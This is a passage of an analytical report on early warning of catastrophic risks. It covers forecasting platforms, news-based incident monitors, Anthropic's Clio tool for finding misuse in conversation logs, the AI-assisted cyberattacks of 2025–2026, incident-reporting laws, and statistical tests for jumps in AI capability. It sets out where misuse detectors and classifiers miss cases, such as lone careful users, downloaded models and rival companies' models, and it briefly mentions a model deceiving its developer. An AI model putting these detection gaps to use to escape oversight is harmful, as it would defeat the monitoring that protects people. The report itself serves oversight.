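More seriously, the Brier score covers only the last part of the pipeline, where forecasters answer questions that someone has already written. If the language models discard an important report, nobody writes a question about it and the score does not change. The score therefore does not count the events Sentinel is meant to detect but misses, so a team with a perfect score could still have a recall of zero.

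An item can get through the filter and still receive little attention. The January brief, for example, has a single line on a federal laboratory in Montana reporting the possible theft, loss or release of a dangerous biological agent in November, about two months earlier, with no probability or follow-up. Such reports usually have an innocent explanation, and the forecasters may well have judged that this one did. But it fits the organisation's stated target better than the race for a seat in Congress, which did get a forecast.

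Sentinel could measure part of its recall with little effort by having someone outside the team write realistic fake reports of an unexplained outbreak or an AI system out of control, slip a few into the feed each month, and count how many reach the forecasters. The test would not cover dangers that nobody has imagined, and the fake reports would have to be removed before publication, but it would provide the first real measurement of the stages that the Brier score leaves out.

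Replacing the forecasters with software does not solve the problem. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced AIRO, a dashboard on which a group of leading language models continually estimates the probability of catastrophic events. It should be much cheaper to update than a human panel, and a sudden rise in its estimates might be a helpful alert. But the experts the institute surveyed put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%. If no catastrophe happens, good and bad estimates of such an unlikely event will receive almost the same Brier scores.

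### Fast monitoring or long scenarios

Sentinel cofounder Sempere became more pessimistic about long-range forecasts of AI because forecasting works badly when nobody knows the right question. It works much better over weeks or months, and a threat that nobody can picture years ahead may be recognisable shortly before it arrives. In the fundraising post, the cofounders add that detailed scenarios depend on many assumptions, so some factor outside the model is very likely to upset them. If each of eight steps in a scenario has an 80% chance of being right, the whole scenario has only a 17% chance. They also expect AI to make dangers more frequent and faster, which would leave less time for studies that take months or years to publish.

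Expert panels have a poor record of predicting when AI milestones and vaccine platforms will arrive. This partly supports the use of news scanners, because monitoring does not require anyone to predict those dates correctly.

The case against news scanners is that their warnings can come too late or lead to no action. With two weeks' notice of the invasion of Ukraine, Sempere and a colleague made about $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed that they could not help enough people to leave or affect the outcome. After the Iranian strikes, part of Sentinel's emergency team met and learned how to convene faster, but took no action. By late 2025 Sentinel was putting less emphasis on emergency response because it lacked money. Some defences also cannot be built in two weeks. The scientists who warned about mirror life thought it was at least ten years away, which gives governments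 time to agree on limits before anyone can make it. A news scanner would find the danger only when somebody was close to making it, or already had.

Monitoring also depends on scenarios more than the argument implies. Somebody has to tell the language models what counts as a precursor, and the cofounders' own plans include new sources "depending on new threat models". A filter would not flag the students' preprint on replay schedules unless somebody had already worked out that a large saving in computation could speed up AI research. The method also needs threats to leave public traces. Armies that mass on a border show up in satellite pictures and on social media, but a sudden advance inside an AI company or an attacker's private preparations may not appear in any of Sentinel's sources until it is too late to prevent the harm.

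The founders want a larger share of catastrophic-risk funding to go to people who watch events as they unfold, including the full $1.6 million budget for Sentinel, though they do not propose abandoning long-range work. They estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. They concede that this may be too optimistic, and nothing in the record so far can confirm or refute it. The better reason to fund such a scanner is that it is cheap and has given early notice of wars, which leave many public traces. A government would need access to records that no news site carries to detect dangers that leave few such traces.

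## Records of AI misuse as early warning

Someone who plans an attack in private may still ask a chatbot for help, and the company that runs the chatbot can search its logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other AI developers look for misuse this way and publish some of what they find. Other records of misuse include press reports, counts kept by security and privacy agencies, and legally required incident reports.

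| Record | What it covers | Delay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press databases | Harm and near misses that journalists write about | A few days after the event becomes news | Anything that stays private |
| Developers' logs | Requests to one company's models | Little for the company, one to nine months for the public | Downloaded models and rival companies' models |
| Agencies' counts | Attacks that victims discover and report | Weeks or months | Often, whether the attacker used AI |
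| Required reports | Serious incidents at large AI developers | 72 hours or 15 days after discovery | Lesser incidents, and any that the developer never discovers |

### Databases built from the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injuries, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards are more useful for early warning because they include near misses.

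OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the software has worked since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant from their summaries. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
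3. The models then classify every article about an event from its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and the monitor drops it if none of them supports either label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

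Each day, the pipeline screens about 1,000 events that are one to four days old. The OECD says in one passage that it finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds 30, but a single analyst could read them all at either rate.

The accuracy of those entries is less clear. The classifier that the monitor used before November 2024 had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% on its test examples, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*. But it identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time, which is too seldom to track a rise in one kind of misuse with much confidence.

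Precision would probably have been lower on live news, where only 1% to 3% of AI events qualify as incidents. If half the test examples were real incidents, the old classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. With the same error rate, its precision would have been about 14% if 2% of events were incidents. That estimate is pessimistic because the developers chose harmless examples that resembled incidents. The current system also checks each event more than once.

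The monitor's first filter uses only a summary of each event, so it may discard an event whose danger is mentioned in just one article, or only near the end of an article, where Uskali found most weak signals. An article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so one long-running story can look like several incidents. A rise in entries may mean misuse has increased, or only that journalists have become more interested in it.

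The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, has also tried using language models to classify reports, because the number of reports could grow dramatically as more people use AI. A second reason, which may matter more for horizon scanning, is that software can reclassify old incidents whenever somebody devises a new category. An analyst who recognised a new kind of misuse in 2026 could then search for earlier examples, much as American analysts went back to old satellite images after hearing about Sverdlovsk.

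### Searching account logs

A developer's logs contain too many conversations for staff to read, and users expect privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to address both problems.

Clio has a language model summarise what each conversation is about, leaving out private details. It converts the summaries into vectors and sorts them into groups with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A model then names and describes each group and arranges thousands of them in a hierarchy. An analyst can explore the groups on a map and colour them by how fast they are growing or how worrying they look. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

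Clio can scan for misuse that nobody has named in advance. In one case it grouped conversations from many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they led staff to a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. Clio also led staff to several accounts reselling access to Claude. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the rule that hides small groups, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts.

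In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is impressive for sorting by topic, but the test does not show how much misuse Clio finds.

Tamkin and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they checked Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag individual conversations. A language model rated how concerning each group of conversations was, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. However, the researchers treated the model's ratings as the truth, so a conversation that both the model and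 the classifiers misjudged would not have shown up as an error. Kohli's panel of nine models, which often made the same mistakes, suggests that this could happen fairly often.

Clio's biggest weakness is that it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Such misuse might come from a careful person with one account. A classifier that checks conversations one at a time would have to pick that person out from millions of harmless users.

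Anthropic also has a team of investigators who follow particular attackers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators give each group a tracking label and estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of its attacks. Where appropriate, they share their findings with the authorities and other companies.

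The report came out on 10 September 2026, so the public learned of some cases about nine months late. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Only one case, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model, so a scanner that watched only those classes would have missed nearly all of the misuse.

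### Cyberattacks from 2025 to 2026

Of the kinds of misuse that could become catastrophic, cyberattacks have the best record for checking whether early reports gave warning of what followed.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. In November Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers automated 80% to 90% of the work.

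In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Software makers then began to fix security flaws at record rates. But Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not visibly risen to match by 22 September. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws.

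Three weeks later, the NCSC said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (reported by Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The increase that the agency's head had described as a prospect had therefore probably already been under way for one or two months.

Japan has the clearest numbers. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the website Nippon.com, gives the privacy commission's count of data breaches through unauthorised access. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the figure for September. Together they give these daily averages:

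| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Companies filed fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, then 830 in 16 days. The jump is far too large to be chance, but several reports may stem from the same attack, because one break-in at a cloud provider can force many of its customers to report. The count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. The commission's figures did not measure AI's part in the increase, and Nippon.com's staff say only that AI is thought to have helped with many of the breaches.

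Somebody with access to the monthly figures could have raised an alert well before October, because by July companies were filing about twice as many reports as in an average month of the previous year. But the commission had never published preliminary figures before and released these only in the second half of October, so until then the best early evidence was available only inside one government office.

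The American government issued its own warning on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the AI-assisted campaigns to "at least October" and says they have hit several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

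None of these agencies gave a count of AI-assisted attacks that a scanner could plot. Japan counted breaches without establishing how many involved AI, while the British and American agencies identified AI's role but described the increase only in words. These records make it reasonable to conclude that AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, but they do not show by how much.

The American warnings also illustrate two smaller problems for automated scanners. Skinner explains that the FBI wrote "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, so a scanner that searched headlines for the usual term would have missed the notice. In the weeks before the notice, outages had disrupted Microsoft's services and several federal agencies. Officials attributed most of these to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security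 incident. A scanner that treated every outage as an attack would have raised one real alarm and several false ones.

### Whether the first cases predicted the surge

Anthropic reported on extortion roughly a year before the rise in attacks that the NCSC dates to September 2026, and on espionage roughly ten months before it. The cases it reported largely matched the form that the later attacks took. In both the extortion and the espionage, an AI agent did work that had once needed a skilled team, which let the attackers reach many organisations at once. The NCSC similarly describes the later attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people alone, but says that they exploit no new kinds of weakness.

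Neither report gave any basis for predicting when such attacks would multiply, or by how much. Two campaigns, one against 17 organisations and the other against about 30, are too few to establish a trend. They would have looked the same in 2025 if defenders had then kept pace and no surge had followed.

The reports were also a poor guide to where later attackers would get their AI. In 2025 the attackers used a commercial model whose developer could watch them and close their accounts. By autumn 2026, according to Martin, attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap downloadable models or with access bought from illegal resellers. By the end of 2024, Clio had detected people reselling access to Claude. In hindsight this looks like a weak signal, but at the time it was mainly a breach of Anthropic's terms, and nothing in the published account connected it with hacking.

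The Five Eyes warning was much more accurate on timing, since the surge began about three months later. Officials pointed to the number of flaws that software makers were finding. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in October alone. Fixes had reached record levels by September, before officials had seen attacks increase. Counts of fixes are published regularly, so a scanner could easily track them alongside measurements of AI capabilities. However, this is only one episode, and more fixes could also mean that defenders were getting ahead.

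A warning about the form of an attack can be useful even without a date. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Under the cost-loss rule, an organisation that read about the 2025 cases had reason to close its known weaknesses even if it thought a surge fairly unlikely, because this costs little compared with a serious breach. The case for an expensive response in 2025, such as restricting programming agents for everyone, would have been much weaker. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a guide that takes the same approach to AI in general. The guide advises governments that cannot estimate the probability of an event to reduce vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread.

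### Reports that the law requires

Japan has these figures because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Most reported breaches are fairly small. Of the 830 in early October, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people and only four affected more than 10 million. The low threshold makes the count useful as a warning, because small incidents are frequent enough to show a change in their rate within weeks.

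American states have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises two of the laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to do so within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

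The shorter deadline could matter in a fast-moving crisis. At early October's rate, Japanese companies would have filed another 620 breach reports in the 12 days between the two deadlines. But both deadlines count only from when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that searches its logs less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

The threshold for reporting matters more than the deadline. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by harm that has already happened, such as injury or death caused by loss of control over a model, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The extortion of 17 organisations would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident. A law designed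 for early warning would also cover near misses and less serious cases, as Japan's does for breaches. Regulators would receive many more reports, most of them unimportant, but Japan's experience suggests that just counting them can be informative.

### Downloaded models and biological misuse

Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no developer logs its use. The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks suggests that this gap already matters for hacking. Defenders can partly fill it with logs from the organisations under attack. Current hacking software is so noisy on a network that it is easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

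The victims of a biological attack may have nothing to detect until people fall ill, and by then the news scanners that watch for epidemics would be detecting the consequences. If somebody prepares an attack with a downloaded model, a warning would have to come from other evidence, such as purchases or a tip from an acquaintance.

Even where logs exist, biological misuse has too few known cases to measure how well a detector works. If a detector's true recall were about 90%, a developer would need about 140 confirmed cases to estimate it to within five percentage points. Confirming a case is also difficult because a student and an attacker may ask the same questions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that conversations cannot definitively show what a user intends.

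A developer cannot measure its detector's recall using only cases the detector found, since the result would always be 100%. Staff can pose as attackers, but that test has the same limit as inserting fake reports into Sentinel's feed.

A better test of a developer's misuse detector would use cases found independently, such as through police investigations or another company's logs. If outsiders identified eight dangerous users and the detector had already flagged six of them, its estimated recall would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 97%. Even this rough estimate would require police forces and rival companies to share cases routinely. It could also be too high, because people who evade the detector may also be good at evading the police.

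## Measuring AI progress to detect sudden jumps

There is more data for detecting sudden jumps in AI progress than for detecting misuse, because companies and outside testers score almost every new AI model, while few cases of misuse are confirmed. The statistical methods for checking those scores against an earlier trend are old and well understood. The harder problems are that the scores may not measure the abilities that matter, and that companies can keep their newest models private.

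### Jumps, accelerations and thresholds

If an index of AI capability normally rises 8 points a year, a one-off jump might add 16 points, or two years' progress, in a single release, after which the index rises 8 points a year again. In a lasting acceleration, no single release stands out, but the index rises 16 points a year from then on. The acceleration is harder to notice at first but matters more in the end, because after five years it has put the index 40 points above the old trend.

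Steady progress can also have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. The first plane to do it was about four times as fast as the best liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calculates that, with enough range, the Wright brothers' first plane would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The record for crossings gave no warning of the jump, but someone who also tracked the range of aircraft could have seen it coming.

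An AI-assisted attack could have a threshold of this kind. Suppose the attack takes 20 steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts. If steady progress raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete about 36%. An index that measures success on single steps would stay on trend throughout, so somebody also has to decide beforehand which success rate is dangerous and watch for it.

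### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures historical jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

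The researchers examined 38 trends, from ship sizes to chess programs. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Many were in trends so irregular that a jump was not very surprising. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events, including the building of an early Egyptian pyramid, the laying of the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the development of nuclear weapons.

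The trends that AI Impacts studied had, on average, about a 0.1% chance each year of a large, robust jump. At that rate, a government that followed 20 such trends would see one about every 50 years. The true rate is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps. It treats the figure as a loose upper bound.

However, the same data give a much higher rate if an analyst counts jumps per new record instead of per year. About 1.4% of the data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. If AI companies set ten new records a year on some measure, that rate implies about a 13% chance of a jump each year, more than a hundred times the other estimate. A rate per year probably understates the risk in a field that moves as fast as AI, but most of these trends had few data points, so the higher figure is a rough guess too.

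A century is also too high a threshold for jumps in AI. Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the neural network boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and the most striking point in the chess data was four years ahead. A single release that delivered two years of AI progress would not have counted as a jump in this study, but it could still catch a government unprepared.

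Jumps and accelerations tend to come together, which may be the most useful finding. The pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump is a reason to prepare for faster progress before anybody can measure the new pace.

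### Telling a change from measurement error

Suppose the invented index has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A 16-point jump would put the next reading about four standard deviations above the old trend, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 readings. A doubling of pace takes much longer to show up. The index would be only 2 points (half a standard deviation) above the old trend after three months, and 8 points (two standard deviations) above it after a year.

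An analyst could simply raise an alert whenever a reading was two errors too high, but one reading in 44 would be that high by chance. The standard method for detecting small, lasting changes is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. Let z be the gap between a reading and the old trend, divided by the error. After each reading the analyst calculates:

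new sum = old sum + z − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

Random gaps mostly cancel out, and subtracting 0.5 each time pulls the sum back towards zero, but a lasting gap accumulates. The analyst raises an alert when the sum passes a limit, usually 4 or 5. The limit determines how often false alarms occur, on average about once in 340 readings with a limit of 4 and once in 940 with a limit of 5.

The table shows these rules applied to 20 independent indices with monthly readings. The delays are calculated assuming that readings after the change fall exactly on the new trend.

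| Rule for an alert | False alarms a year, all 20 indices | Detects a 16-point jump | Detects a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading two errors above trend | 5.5 | At the first reading | After 12 months |
| Cumulative sum above 4 | 0.7 | At the second reading | After 10 months |
| Cumulative sum above 5 | 0.3 | At the second reading | After 11 months |

The cumulative sum is slightly slower to detect the jump, but an analyst can fix that by also raising an alert for any single reading 3.5 errors above trend. This would add only one false alarm in about 18 years.

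These false-alarm rates are far lower than those of the scanner that sorted 520,000 documents a year, because the monitor takes only 240 readings. The monitor's main drawback is its delay. If a company used the students' replay-schedule method in a model in June and the index jumped by 16 points, the alert would come five months after the preprint appeared, though still five months before the press noticed. If the method only doubled the pace of progress, the press would notice before the alert came.

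Real indices are also harder to monitor than the invented one. The analyst has to estimate the old trend from a few years of scores, and a flaw in one benchmark can push many readings in the same direction. Readings arrive only when somebody releases or tests a model. With one reading a quarter, the sum would take 15 months to pass 4 after the pace of progress doubled.

### Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon

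Single benchmarks wear out quickly, so Epoch AI combines at least four scores per model, from more than three dozen benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A combined index of this kind estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, so a model can have a rating without taking every test. For a similar index of mathematics, the group used this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

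Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the main index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity. As in a backtest, they checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test.

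On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several accelerating curves predicted progress nearly as well, so the exact pace is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup AI companies have not trained for, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

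This acceleration was real and large, but the index could not have given early warning of it. Epoch AI introduced the index in October 2025 and used it to identify a possible acceleration about 18 months earlier, near April 2024. Epoch AI also moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. An analyst who compared new scores with old ones that had not been recalculated might mistake the revision for a jump.

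METR's measure is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

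METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once the companies' new training method took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The slowdown had not come by November. METR's latest report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), it found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. Progress on this measure is therefore much faster than before 2024, but the published figures show no further acceleration during 2026.

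The new report also covers tasks that software cannot grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A monitor built only on tasks that software can grade would therefore exaggerate how close AI is to doing research on its own.

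### Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. But the sizes of naval ships fitted an accelerating curve better, and on that curve it was 11 or 13 years ahead. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but Grace found no clear jump in the energy a given sum could buy.

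AI measures have the same problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same size. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so the size of a jump has no definite meaning.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, based on METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could improve quickly over the easier range and appear to have made a breakthrough. This can't explain the recent growth, though, because the leading models passed 30 minutes before 2026.

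Lewis's objection is convincing against statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast", but less convincing against the claim that something changed at a particular time. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve, so it can create or hide a gradual acceleration. It can change the size of a sudden jump, but can't create or remove one. A break that appears in several measures at the same date, as the one in Epoch AI's data did, is therefore fairly good evidence of a real change, although all the measures may still share a bias towards tasks that AI companies train for.

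The combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. An analyst should therefore monitor each company separately as well as the total.

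### Testing the monitors on 2025 and 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of two measures that changed dramatically within about a year. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

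A cumulative sum would have been little help here because the index was new and had no earlier trend. It also started so near zero that agents could have improved a lot beforehand without finishing any more projects. Whether the final step, from 21% to 41.3%, was a jump depends on the scale, since it was more than half of the year's gain in percentage points but only one of about four doublings. The gain over the whole year is impressive on either scale, but three scores are too few to show whether the pace changed.

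The other measure is the number of famous mathematics problems solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

This series would have been very useful for monitoring. At the old rate of less than one solution a year, two of these problems would be solved in the same month by chance only about once in 30 years, so an analyst could have raised an alert as soon as that happened. But djbinder published the count in December, after the wave of solutions. The table shows the order of events.

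| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
| April to August | The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rises from 4% to 25% |
| By July | AI has made major contributions to research without human help, for example on the unit distance problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases results on 372 open problems |
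| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proves the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models |

AI progress appeared first on the Erdős problems, and at least one group correctly predicted what would follow. When Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems, its *FrontierMath* page stated that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* could cite the unit distance problem as an example. On 3 August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* could still fairly describe answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest successes in mathematics, but that description was out of date two months later.

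The early signs showed the direction of change but not its date or size, as with the early reports of AI-assisted hacking. Leading forecasters and many specialists were surprised when AI solved a Millennium Problem. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes Tim Santens, who had thought one of the October results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

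The share of preprints that acknowledge AI is the best candidate for an automated early indicator. Software can count acknowledgements every month, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* page showed the August figure on 18 September, more than two weeks before OpenAI's release. The share rose from 4% to 25% in four months. That rise is far too large to be noise, though it could partly come from authors disclosing AI use more often. The share of preprints that credit AI with a substantial contribution, which was 6% in August, is a better measure of what AI could do.

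Counts of announcements need more careful interpretation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published papers on 372 of them at once. A monitor that counted by publication date would show a large jump on 6 October, although the model had found the results earlier. It would also have to subtract the three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn by 10 October. The success rate matters as much as the total, because a company can produce more results by posing more problems.

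*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, also predicted faster progress in AI research, with AI speeding up the work of AI companies. Several of the project's forecasters later came to expect this to happen more slowly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calls the latest evidence from Anthropic very unexpected and concludes that events are about five months ahead of the scenario. A monitor that tracked only the forecasters' revised estimates would have missed that their original scenario was closer to what happened.

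### Progress inside companies

That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the closest look outsiders have had at a leading AI company. The evaluators spent 11 weeks with access to internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

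Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The estimate is therefore more uncertain than the interval suggests, although every analysis shows some acceleration.

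METR also guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which matters because AI-assisted progress could produce better AI and so accelerate further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers the simpler explanation that Anthropic may just have adopted the same training methods as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance then. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company sped up once.

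METR agrees that other causes probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, which narrows the disagreement. Future data could help settle it, since Anthropic's pace should keep rising beyond double if AI assistance is the main cause but level off if the company caught up on a training method. By the earlier calculation, though, an outside monitor would need most of a year to detect a second doubling.

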